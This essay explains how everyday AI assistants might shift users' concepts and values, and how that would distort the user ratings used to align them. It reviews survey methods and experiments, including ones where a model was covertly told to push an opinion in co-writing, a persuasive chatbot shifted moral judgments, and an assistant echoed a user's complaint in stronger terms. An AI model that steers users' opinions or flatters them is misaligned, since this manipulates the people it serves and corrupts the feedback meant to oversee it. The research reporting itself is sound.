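# How deployed AI assistants change the categories their users reason with, and which users' values to judge them by

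## What it means for an assistant to change a category

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that converse in ordinary language and help people with work, study and private matters. Alignment is the effort to make such systems do what people want, or what is good for them, and developers check progress largely by asking people. This check works best if people's standards are independent of the assistant they are judging, but after months of daily use they may not be. A person may come to apply words such as "friend", "fact" or "creative work" to different things than before, or on different grounds, and the assistant may be part of the reason.

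Ruth, an invented user, would not have called any software a friend a year ago. If a survey had asked her to rate an assistant "as a friend" from 0 to 10, she would have given it a 2 and explained that a friend is somebody who can need something from you. She began using an assistant for recipes, then for advice about her sister, and eventually she was using it most evenings. She now calls it a friend and gives it a 9.

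The developer could explain the seven-point gain in several ways. The assistant may have become better at the things Ruth always wanted from a friend. Ruth may have learned something new about the assistant. Or she may have stopped requiring that a friend be able to need her, in which case the score rose even though the assistant came no closer to what she used to want.

That last possibility is a problem for alignment because the rating is meant to judge the assistant, but the assistant has helped shape the standard behind it. A developer could unintentionally raise the score by lowering what users expect of a friend. The 9 isn't necessarily worthless, though. People's ideas of friendship also change through marriages, novels and moves to a new city, and they often think their later idea is wiser. Ruth may think so too, and she may be right.

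### Why ratings matter so much

Developers also use ratings like Ruth's to build assistants, so her standard affects more than a final grade. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then shows people pairs of its answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual version, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The chance is even when the scores are equal and about 73 percent when A leads by one point. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn high scores. The raters may be paid workers or ordinary users, and many developers add judgments from other AI models. The formula has no term for the rater's standard. If raters start to expect something different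 from a good answer, the scores change, and nothing in the reward model shows whether the answers or the standard changed.

### Preferences, values and categories

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. Ruth, for example, would rather talk to the assistant tonight than phone her sister. A value is something a person considers worth having or doing and uses to judge her options. Ruth thinks that friends matter more than money. The alignment target is whatever an AI system should be aligned with, which might be a user's preferences, values or considered judgement.

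A category, or concept, is what a person uses to group things as the same kind. It includes the criteria for belonging and what follows from belonging. A conception is a person's set of beliefs about a category, and it can change while the category stays the same.

Preferences and values both depend on categories. If Ruth starts to count something else as a friend, her belief that "friends matter more than money" can have different practical consequences, even though she would still state it in the same words. Her answers to a questionnaire about her values would not change. Aligning assistants with users' values instead of their preferences, which many people would regard as an improvement, therefore does not remove the problem.

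### Four things that can change

When someone starts to talk about friends differently, at least four things may have happened, and they can happen separately.

A user may have changed only the word they use. Ruth may call the assistant "my friend" the way a gardener might say it of an old spade, and deny that it is her friend if asked seriously. The reverse also happens. A user who is embarrassed to call the assistant a friend may still treat it as one in every other respect.

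A user may start applying a word to new things without changing her category, if her criteria for the word stay the same. Suppose Ruth has always held that a friend cares how she is, and she now comes to believe that the assistant cares. She would stop counting it as a friend if she became convinced that this new belief was false. The product can also change. If her rule is that a friend remembers what she said last month, and the developer adds a memory feature, the assistant may now meet that same rule.

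Ruth's criteria for friendship may have changed. In that case, she no longer requires that a friend be able to need her, but does require that a friend be available when she wants to talk and never irritable. These criteria would also change how she classifies people. A colleague who takes three days to answer a message would hardly count as a friend, while a patient stranger on a helpline nearly would. When someone reclassifies cases that don't involve software, that is some evidence that their criteria have changed.

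Finally, Ruth may have changed her view of what follows from friendship. She might count the same people as friends, for the same reasons as before, but no longer think that friendship obliges her to visit them in hospital or to put up with being told she is wrong. A list of her friends would not reveal this change. It may also be the most harmful of the four changes, and the harm would fall on people who never rate the assistant.

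### How technologies unsettle concepts

Philosophers of technology have studied this as conceptual disruption, in which a technology unsettles existing concepts. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on socially disruptive technologies, Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues discuss technologies that leave people deeply uncertain how to classify things. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, a later chapter by Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023), describes three kinds of disruption, following a scheme Jeroen Hopster drew up with Guido Löhr. Social robots provide an example of each.

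People have a conceptual gap when they lack a concept they need. Moral philosophers commonly distinguish moral agents, who can act rightly or wrongly, from moral patients, whom others can wrong. If an intelligent machine deserves some moral standing, neither a reflective human nor a sentient animal is a good model for it, and people may need a new concept.

In a conceptual overlap, more than one existing concept seems to fit, and people do not know which to prefer. For example, they perceive a social robot as alive in some sense while knowing that it is not.

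A conceptual misalignment is harder to notice. An existing concept seems to fit the new thing and people apply it easily, but their use of it does not express the values they would, on reflection, want it to express. For example, people can easily extend the concept of a moral patient to robots, but the computer scientist Joanna Bryson worries that doing so could damage the ability to govern.

Ruth's case, if anything is wrong with it, looks most like a misalignment. She is not puzzled about whether the assistant is her friend. Hopster and colleagues also allow for "silent" conceptual change, which happens without a prior disruption. People apply an old concept to a new domain, as with "digital well-being" or "genetic privacy", and its meaning may widen. Disruption can also occur without conceptual change. Social media made it hard to say where the democratic public sphere is, yet people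 arguably still have the same concept of it, with several competing conceptions. So a developer who looks only for confused users will miss some changes and suspect others that never took place. Disruption also depends on culture, since a robot does little to unsettle the distinction between animate and inanimate in a community that already ascribes agency to artefacts.

To judge whether a concept is misaligned, we need to know what its users would want on reflection. If an assistant has influenced both the concept and how its users reflect, someone must first decide whose reflection counts.

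Samuela Marchiori and the philosopher Kevin Scharp give a more exact account of what it takes to change a concept, and *Conceptualising conceptual resilience* (Marchiori and Sta. Maria, 2026) builds on it. They treat disruption as an interruption in how a concept functions, and explain many disruptions by the concept's constitutive principles, which are statements that people who have the concept presuppose and expect others to presuppose. You can find one by imagining someone denying it. If a man sincerely says that dogs are not animals, his listener has some reason to think he means something else by "dog". The reason is not decisive, because he may mean what everyone else means and hold strange beliefs about dogs.

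A constitutive principle can also be false, and new facts may then conflict with it. Hopster and colleagues give the example of planets. It seemed close to a conceptual truth that the sun has only a few planets, until better instruments revealed many objects similar to Pluto. The International Astronomical Union responded by redefining "planet", which excluded Pluto. Principles may also conflict with one another, with values or with social norms, and Marchiori and Sta. Maria identify the conflict with values as misalignment. On this account, a concept changes when its constitutive principles change. Disruption is a separate, earlier event, and people may get over it without changing their principles.

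The test gives clear results for some claims about friendship. If someone says "my best friend has never heard of me", most listeners will wonder what the speaker means by "friend". The result is unclear for Ruth's old requirement that a friend be able to need something from you, because competent speakers disagree about it and no official body defines friendship the way the astronomical union defines astronomical terms. So for everyday words, the account explains well what a change of concept would be, but leaves a lot of room for disagreement about whether one has happened.

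### Concepts or only conceptions?

Löhr has asked whether technologies change people's concepts or only their conceptions. The distinction goes back to the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought people can share the concept of justice but have different conceptions of it. In *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, van de Poel (2025) follows Löhr in defining a conception as a particular interpretation of a concept, made up of beliefs and typical ways of applying it. Conceptions of the same concept usually compete and often contradict each other.

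Ruth's two scores are comparable only if her concept of friendship has stayed the same. If only her conception of friendship has changed, she gave the 2 and the 9 in answer to the same question. She has changed her mind about it, and she may be right or wrong. Evidence and argument could still sway her. For example, somebody could explain how the developer designed the assistant's warmth, and she might go back to her 2. If her concept has changed, she was answering two different questions that use the same word. She could agree with her earlier self on every fact about the assistant and still give it a different score, so subtracting 2 from 9 would not measure an improvement in anything.

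The philosopher Peter Strawson made a related complaint that philosophers who replace ordinary concepts with more exact ones change the subject. Hopster and colleagues grant that astronomers changed the subject when they redefined "planet", but reply that the change left science better off. This reply is convincing for planets but applies less easily to Ruth, because the astronomers knowingly chose their change, whereas she may not know that her criteria have changed.

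Another possibility is to add a narrower concept and leave the general ones unchanged. Brain death may be an example. From the 1950s, mechanical ventilators could sustain heart activity in patients who had no brain activity, and doctors did not know whether to treat these patients as alive or dead. A committee at Harvard proposed the concept of brain death. Van de Poel argues that the committee added a narrower concept for comatose patients, to settle specific questions such as how to care for them and when surgeons may take their organs. On this view, the general concepts of life and death stayed the same, and medicine did not redefine death.

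Users of assistants might do the same. "AI friend" could become a narrow concept with its own criteria, alongside an unchanged concept of a friend. Ruth's 9 would be a high mark on a new scale, and her sister and colleagues would keep their places on the old one. This looks like the least harmful outcome, since narrow concepts can usually coexist without contradiction. But it may not last, because Van de Poel also observes that a narrow concept can become general once people use it in other contexts. Someone who spends every evening with an AI friend has many occasions to apply the concept's criteria to people.

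Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between concept and conception. Van de Poel concedes that if concepts are devices for categorizing, as many psychologists think, they come close to what other writers call conceptions. *Conceptual Change in Perspective* approaches the question through how people treat one another in conversation. Speakers whose accounts of a subject seem incompatible still take each other to be saying the same thing when they are trying to understand it correctly. By that measure, Ruth may share a concept with her earlier self if both are trying to work out what friendship is. The case for a shared concept is weaker if she has merely grown used to another way of talking.

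Someone evaluating an assistant can leave part of this dispute open and ask only whether Ruth's criteria, or the consequences she draws, have changed, since either change would make it unsafe to compare her two ratings on one scale. The evaluator then needs to determine whether one of her categories has changed or whether she judges as she always did and just thinks better of the assistant. If a category has changed, the evaluator also needs to decide whether to judge the assistant by her earlier standard, her current one, or how she came to exchange one for the other.

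## How to tell a changed category from a changed opinion

The simplest way to find out whether an assistant has changed its users is to survey them before they start using it and again some months later. Organizational psychologists often evaluate training programs this way, but the design has a known weakness. Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980) point out in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* that two scores are comparable only if they share a scale, and that in self-reports part of the scale is in the respondent's head.

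Surveying more people does not help, since thousands of users may change their standards in the same direction. If developers choose at random who gets the assistant and compare the two groups, they can tell whether it caused a difference in the answers, but not whether users changed their opinion, their category or how they use the survey's rating scale.

### Three ways for a score to change

In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied efforts to improve how organizations work, distinguished alpha, beta and gamma change. Plainer names for these are real change, recalibration and redefinition.

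Redefinition (gamma) happens when people change their understanding of what they are rating. Bedeian and colleagues give the example of "peer leadership", which may mean something quite different to people after a course on the subject. Comparing their earlier and later scores is then nearly meaningless. Recalibration (beta) happens when people understand the thing as before but use the numbers differently, so that they now give a 3 to behavior they used to give a 2. Real change (alpha) is the difference that remains after researchers rule out redefinition and recalibration.

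Ruth's score could have risen in any of these ways. If a new memory feature gave her something she always wanted from a friend, the rise is "real change". The term is slightly misleading, because it covers any changed opinion, even a false one. Her score would rise in the same way if she came to believe, wrongly, that the assistant misses her when she is away.

Suppose that a year ago Ruth gave a 9 only to one friend, who had sat with her in hospital, and that she now gives a 9 to anyone she is glad to hear from. This is recalibration. Her idea of friendship and her opinion of the assistant haven't changed, but she rates everyone higher, including the assistant. If she has instead stopped requiring that a friend be able to need her, that is redefinition. Her rating of the assistant goes up, but her ratings of people who counted as friends mainly because they relied on her may go down.

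Health researchers have a similar problem with patients who rate their own quality of life. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, proposed a model of response shift. When their health changes, patients adapt, for example by comparing themselves with other patients or reordering their goals. How they adapt depends partly on their personality and circumstances. As they adapt, they may change their internal standards, their values and their idea of what quality of life is, and all of this affects how they rate their quality of life.

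Changed internal standards correspond to recalibration, and a changed idea of quality of life corresponds to redefinition. The older scheme has no counterpart for the change in values. Ruth might still want both honesty and availability from a friend but care more about availability than she used to. If the weights she gives these criteria change enough, she will classify people differently even though the criteria are the same, so an evaluator has good reason to treat a large change in weights as a change of category.

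Sprangers and Schwartz also regard response shift as part of how people cope with illness, not merely as an error in the data. A patient who can no longer walk but rates her life as highly as before may have filled in the form correctly. Likewise, if an evaluator finds a response shift in Ruth, her two ratings are not comparable, but the later one is not necessarily worse.

### Checking the scale

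If people may be using the numbers on a scale differently, researchers can ask them to rate something that stays the same. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) does this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, a post on a Harvard blog, quotes two vignettes from a survey about mobility. Paul runs 20 km twice a week and plays soccer, and Mary jogs 4 km twice a week. Every respondent reads the same descriptions, so two respondents who rate Paul and Mary differently are probably using the scale differently, and researchers can adjust their self-ratings to account for this.

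A developer could write vignettes about friendship and show them to Ruth at both surveys. In one, Dana phones most Sundays and asks for help when she moves house. In another, Omar is always glad to chat but has never asked anyone for anything. At the start, Ruth gives Omar a 4, Dana a 7 and the assistant a 2. A year later, she gives Omar a 6, Dana a 9 and the assistant a 9. Omar and Dana each gained two points although their vignettes stayed the same, so about two points of the assistant's seven-point gain are probably recalibration. The other five still need an explanation.

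Now suppose that Omar had instead gone from 4 to 9 and Dana from 7 to 5. Stretching or shifting a scale can't reverse the order of two people, so Ruth must be judging them by different criteria than before. The developer could no longer use Omar and Dana to correct her score, because her new criteria affect their ratings too. Vignettes can be used to correct for recalibration but only to detect redefinition, and they can't be used even for that if they don't differ on the criterion that changed. The correction for recalibration will also be wrong if Ruth uses a stricter scale for people than for software.

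Bedeian and colleagues proposed a check that needs no invented people. In both surveys, respondents rate how things are and how they would like them to be. For each respondent, researchers fit a line, Y = a + bX, that predicts the later ideal ratings (Y) from the earlier ones (X). If a is about 0 and b is about 1, the respondent has not recalibrated. If a is 1 and b is 1, each old rating is worth one point more on the new scale, so Ruth's old 2 becomes a 3 and her gain shrinks from seven points to six. If her two sets of ideal ratings hardly correlate, the questions may now mean something else to her. But ideals can change too. If Ruth comes to want more of everything from a friend, her ideal ratings will rise just as they would if she had recalibrated. Terborg (1982), in *On the Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, concluded that the technique can cause serious problems of interpretation.

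Researchers can also use a then-test, in which they ask Ruth at the second survey to rate the assistant as it was a year ago, by the standard she uses now. If she answers 5, the three points between this and her original 2 come from her change of standard, and the four points between 5 and 9 are improvement as she sees it today. The calculation depends on her memory, and people who believe they have changed may adjust their memories to fit. Software evaluators have an advantage over doctors here, because a developer who has kept the old version can let Ruth use it again and give it a new rating. But even a perfect then-test does not separate recalibration from redefinition. Ruth would answer 5 whether her standard changed because she is more generous with numbers or because she now means something else by "friend".

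### Looking at the criteria

Tests of measurement invariance use the pattern of many people's answers to several questions. Suppose users rate statements such as "I can talk to it whenever I want" and "It tells me when I am wrong". For each statement j, researchers assume that

x_j = τ_j + λ_j·η + ε_j

where x_j is the user's answer and η is how much of a friend the user considers the assistant to be. The loading λ_j is how strongly the answer depends on η, the intercept τ_j is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε_j is everything else that affects the answer. Researchers fit this model to both surveys and check whether the loadings and intercepts can stay the same without the model fitting much worse. If only the intercepts differ, users have probably recalibrated. If the loadings differ, or one underlying attitude no longer explains the answers, users may have redefined friendship.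 For example, being told that one is wrong might no longer have anything to do with it.

The psychologist Neal Schmitt tried an early version of this approach on a questionnaire about human needs, which people answered before and after starting a job. Schmitt altered the data to imitate recalibration, and the analysis detected the change.

These tests need a large sample, and they can miss a response shift. If users raise their answers to all the statements in proportion to the loadings, the rise appears in the model as a real change in η. The loadings can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's concept of friendship. Once every assistant has a good memory, for instance, a question about memory no longer distinguishes the assistants that users consider friends. The results also describe a group, whereas Rapkin and Schwartz (2019), in *Advancing quality-of-life research by deepening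 our understanding of response shift*, argue that response shift is about how individuals change their thinking. They recommend studying appraisal, meaning how a person arrives at an answer. An interviewer could ask Ruth, for example, whom she was comparing the assistant with when she gave it a 9.

A more direct method is to ask users to rank the criteria. Ruth might get a list that includes "can need something from me", "is there when I want to talk" and "tells me when I am wrong", and put the items in order of importance for friendship. A ranking has no numerical scale to recalibrate, and it should reveal both redefinition and a change in weights. But people don't always classify things by the criteria they profess. Ruth could rank "can need something from me" first and still call the assistant a friend. She also can't rank a criterion that the researchers left off the list, and the words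 on the list can change meaning for her. If she now counts a warm reply as "caring", she may still rank caring where she did before.

Researchers can also compare how people use a word in texts from different years. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) discusses this method in connection with "concept creep", the broadening of harm-related concepts such as bullying and trauma. These concepts can expand horizontally, to cover new kinds of harm, or vertically, to cover milder ones. Researchers measure vertical expansion by checking whether a word increasingly appears in less emotionally intense contexts. Results have been mixed for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma.

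A corpus can provide evidence of redefinition across a whole population without a survey. But the words that appear around a given word also change when different people start writing or when the same people write about different things. Few corpora record which writers use an assistant. And since assistants now write a good deal of text themselves, an apparent change in human usage may come partly from text that assistants wrote.

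The last instrument is sorting, in which researchers describe borderline cases and ask users whether each one is a friend, varying one feature at a time to see which features matter. At least some of the cases should not involve AI, because a new opinion of the assistant would not change how Ruth sorts people. Of these instruments, sorting comes closest to testing what it means to have a category, but its results can depend on which other cases a person has seen recently.

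### Categories that widen when examples become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed in seven experiments with Harvard students that people can expand a category when examples of it become rare. In the first experiment, 21 participants saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. For half of the participants, 50 percent of the dots came from the bluer half of the range throughout. For the rest, that share was 50 percent for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6 percent by dot 351. As blue dots became rare, these participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who saw a constant mix did not make this shift.

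The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop was sudden. In another experiment, they asked some participants to be consistent and offered some of that group a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The bonus reduced the effect but did not remove it, and participants who were only asked to be consistent showed a somewhat larger effect than those given no instruction. When blue dots became more common, participants' category of blue shrank.

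Levari and colleagues then tested social and moral categories. They showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces and asked whether each person was a threat. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see a threat in faces they had previously judged harmless. Finally, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals that online raters had scored for how ethical they were. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it would relieve itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching. In one group, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent, and these students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals.

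The mix of examples was enough to produce this change in the students, without argument, flattery or AI. An assistant might also change the mix of examples a user encounters. If most of Ruth's conversations are with an assistant that is never irritable, she encounters irritability less often and may begin to hear it in her sister's ordinary tone of voice. These experiments did not test that hypothesis.

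One explanation of the effect is the psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, in which people judge a thing partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among all the examples. For example, a dot might be 45 percent of the way from the purple end to the blue end. At first, about 45 percent of the dots are more purple than this one. When only 6 percent of dots come from the blue half, that share rises to about 85 percent. If position and rank count equally, the dot's score rises from 0.45 to about 0.65. Someone who calls everything above 0.5 "blue" will then change their answer, though neither the dot nor their cut-off has changed. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that Levari later tested this account by also widening the range of the rarer category, which reduced or eliminated the effect. They add that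 it is unclear whether people make lasting changes to their categories or just respond to what they have recently seen.

Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment online and analyzed answers from 51 people. Without feedback, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue when blue became rare, as in the original study. When the program told them after each dot whether they were right, they called fewer of them blue. In both versions, participants could tell the colors apart about as well as before, but they changed how blue a dot had to look before they called it blue. Users get no such feedback about who is a friend, so the version without feedback probably applies better to Ruth.

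The findings outside the color task are less secure. An experiment published in 2022 found that young women judged more bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common on their screens. Transparent Replications (2024), a project that repeats published psychology experiments, repeated this one with 201 women. It estimated the key effect at 0.53, against 3.85 in the original study, and could not distinguish it from zero. It attributed this to the design, because women in the group that saw more thin bodies rarely saw the ambiguous bodies on which the effect should appear. In a reply posted with the replication, the original researchers pooled both samples, 620 women, and found a clear effect, but two thirds of those women came from their own experiment. They described the replication's results as weak-to-moderate evidence for the effect.

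The effect also depends on who is judging and what they are judging. In *Changes in the Prevalence of Muscular, but Not Thin, Bodies*, Devine, Germain and colleagues found the effect in young men's judgments when muscular bodies became more common, but not when thin ones did. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite evidence that older adults in particular are not susceptible.

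Whether these results show "concept change" is debatable. Lyu's participants still judged the dots only by color but moved the cut-off, which is more like recalibrating a category than redefining it. But *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports that the mix of examples also affected how similar the colors looked to people who were not sorting them. Context may therefore affect more than where people draw a line. Either way, if Ruth sorts a few borderline cases differently after a year, that alone does not show that she has a new concept of friendship.

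### What a study needs before it can claim a changed category

A study needs measurements from before people start using the assistant, and a comparison group, such as a holdout group that does not get it. Without these, researchers cannot separate the assistant's influence from that of other events in the same period.

Both groups should sort the same cases at both times, in the same mix and with no feedback, so that the test itself does not move the boundary. Some cases should involve only people. Cases that involve an assistant should state all the relevant facts, such as that it remembers past conversations and has no needs of its own, and users should take these facts as given. If Ruth classifies such a case differently a year later, a new belief about her own assistant is a much less likely explanation. If the study reports any ratings, it also needs vignettes or a similar check that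 users apply the scale in the same way.

Researchers should measure the criteria separately, by ranking or by interview, and say in advance which cases should change category if a given criterion changes. If Ruth no longer cares whether a friend can need her, she should now count Omar as a friend, but her view of a person who is hard to reach should stay the same. If her standards had loosened generally, she would count both as friends. Researchers should also repeat the sorting after users have spent time away from the assistant, because a shift that disappears within days may only reflect what they had recently seen.

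The researchers can reasonably claim that the assistant changed a category if users, but not the comparison group, reclassify the people in the predicted way, if the users' rankings of the criteria change to match, and if both changes last. With only a rise from 2 to 9, they can claim only that users now give a higher number.

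## How talking with an assistant alters the terms people judge in

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant whether to lend her sister money again. The assistant lists some considerations and says more about Ruth's savings than about her sister's rent. It uses the phrase "healthy boundaries", which Ruth repeats on the phone the next day. It helps her write a message saying no, and when she rereads it, she takes it as a record of what she thinks. She remarks that her sister can be demanding, and the assistant agrees in slightly stronger terms. Ruth also hears a radio program about whether chatbots can be friends, as does her sister, who has never used one.

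Each of these steps could affect how Ruth judges what sisters or friends owe each other, even though the assistant never argued with her about it. Researchers have studied most of these steps separately, and some of the effects last much longer than others.

### Choosing what to weigh

An assistant that recommends nothing still selects which considerations to mention and how much to say about each. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether talking with such an assistant changes people's priorities. In each of three phases, 200 US adults read a dilemma posted online, wrote advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Every dilemma set personal interests against ties to other people. One was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. In another, a 23-year-old wanted to move out but provided most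 of the care for a younger sibling.

In the second phase, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 with each) for up to ten minutes. The prompt named no values and told the assistant to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending an action or arguing for any value. The other 50 read a fixed text, compiled from the same three models' output, that restated considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI in the first or third phase.

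The questionnaire describes people who care about various things, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating, so that only the relative importance of the values counted, and then calculated

personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE)/7 − (5·CO + 5·ST)/10

OC is openness to change, SE is self-enhancement (achievement and power), CO is conservation (security and tradition), and ST is self-transcendence (concern for others). Each is weighted by the number of questions about it. A score of zero means personal and social values matter equally.

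All four groups began with a slightly more social than personal focus. From the first phase to the second, personal focus rose more in the groups that talked to an assistant than in the control group, which read the fixed text. The difference was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These are small to medium effects relative to the variation among participants at the start (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). They came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, while ratings for concern for others hardly fell. One task later, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant.

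So an assistant can move people's priorities in the same direction even when its developer has told it to stay neutral. The reason is less clear. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time to think may explain part of the effect. Rahman and colleagues suspect that commercial models share a Western emphasis on personal achievement, but they did not test this. Participants who rated their assistant more highly did not shift detectably more than those who rated it lower.

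### Supplying the words

Participants in the same experiment also reused their assistant's language, though they rarely copied whole phrases. Their advice shared more words with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma.

People who write with an assistant can paste in a word without adopting it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore studied speech, using 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted conversation. For each word ChatGPT favors, they estimated how common it would have been without ChatGPT, using a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 percent above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after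 the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), another study of unscripted speech, found that plainer words similar in meaning to "delve" did not rise with it, and "explore" became about 3 percent rarer.

Yakura and colleagues could not tell from the podcasts which speakers had used ChatGPT, so they also ran an experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

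### Writing with the user

When an assistant completes a user's sentences, she may read an argument that appears to be her own. This could matter because people infer their attitudes partly from their own behavior. Rahman and colleagues also cite evidence that people who tailor a message to an audience later remember and evaluate the message's subject in line with what they wrote.

Experiments on this began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. Two other groups saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. A hidden instruction made the model argue that social media is good for society in one of these groups and bad for society in the other. Independent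 judges found that the posts leaned toward the view the model was instructed to argue. Participants' answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this happens by interviewing 19 writers while replaying their sessions and analyzing the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had finished thinking of their own ideas. Writers then turned to deciding whether they agreed, and built on the suggestion if they did. Topics from the suggestions tended to appear in the final essays even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

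Warning people about the bias may not help. In a March 2026 follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, as summarized by Rahman and colleagues, warnings did not reduce the influence, and interactive suggestions moved attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as static text. The second result suggests that the arguments themselves explain only part of the influence.

Warnings may work better when people can check the answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, first with an AI's recommendations and later alone. Those warned about AI errors picked up less of its bias. Participants could check the recommendations against the cells, whereas someone writing about social media has no comparable way to check a suggested opinion.

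### Echoing judgments back

An AI system that learns from human judgments can amplify the bias in them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65 percent of new groups as more sad.

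The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When labels are only weakly related to the faces, a network can often predict them best by always choosing the more common label. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with two artificial sets of labels, both 53 percent "more sad". A network trained on otherwise accurate labels kept the bias at 3 percentage points, while one trained on random labels classified every group of faces as "more sad".

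New participants then did the task with the biased network. In each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. They had shown almost no bias beforehand, but by the last block they answered "more sad" 61 percent of the time before seeing the network's answer. When the researchers put people in the network's place, participants' bias did not grow. Participants who believed the network was a person also became more biased, but less so, which suggests that the label "AI" added to its influence.

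The same kind of learning can improve judgment. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm made better estimates of their own. So an evaluator can't assume that every sign of influence is harmful.

This experiment only partly resembles Ruth's situation. The network learned from one group of people and influenced another, whereas her assistant responds to what she has just told it. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that the values assistants express partly mirror the user's, and training an assistant on users' approval may reward it for agreeing with them. The face experiment cannot show whether a person's view of their sister grows stronger over many such conversations, as the bias about faces did.

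### Talk about AI that reaches everyone

In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) propose two pathways, one public and one private, by which AI can loosen the criteria people use to make sense of the world. Ruth's sister, for example, might change her idea of a friend without ever talking to an assistant.

Public talk about AI can change the terms people judge in. Pollak and colleagues imagine a household that hardly uses language models but still sees advertisements for a new household "companion" and hears warnings about deepfakes that make its members doubt ordinary evidence. They may become less sure what counts as an agent or as proof. Private conversation with an assistant may change how people form beliefs as well as what they believe. For example, an assistant's warmth and memory of past chats might lead users to give more weight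 to what it tells them.

The pathways could reinforce each other. Someone who has heard experts seriously discuss whether AI systems are persons may find it easier to treat one as a person after a remarkable conversation with it. Pollak and colleagues also suggest that older people may find it more unsettling to revise their views about machines, because they start with a firmer distinction between machines and persons.

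Pollak and colleagues propose both pathways but did not estimate how many people either one affects, or how strongly. If the public pathway exists, studies that compare users with a holdout group would miss part of AI's total effect, because people who are kept from the assistant still hear the talk. Vocabulary might spread in a similar way. In a computer simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a word favored by one highly connected source reached people who had no direct contact with it.

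### What lasted and what faded

Rahman's participants lost their new priorities within one session, but Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found effects after two weeks. They asked 53 people, mostly young adults in Hong Kong, to rate on a 9-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four others in neutral, non-moral conversations. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5.

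When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral chats. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people answer again, which would produce the same pattern, but Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this out. However, the sample was small, and only 47 participants returned.

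At least two differences could explain why these effects lasted and Rahman's did not. Teng's chatbot argued for a particular answer, while Rahman's assistants were told to argue for none. Teng and colleagues also asked about the same scenarios again, so participants could have remembered the arguments or their own second rating, whereas Rahman and colleagues changed both the dilemma and the questions. People may keep a conclusion about a particular case but soon lose a general change of emphasis.

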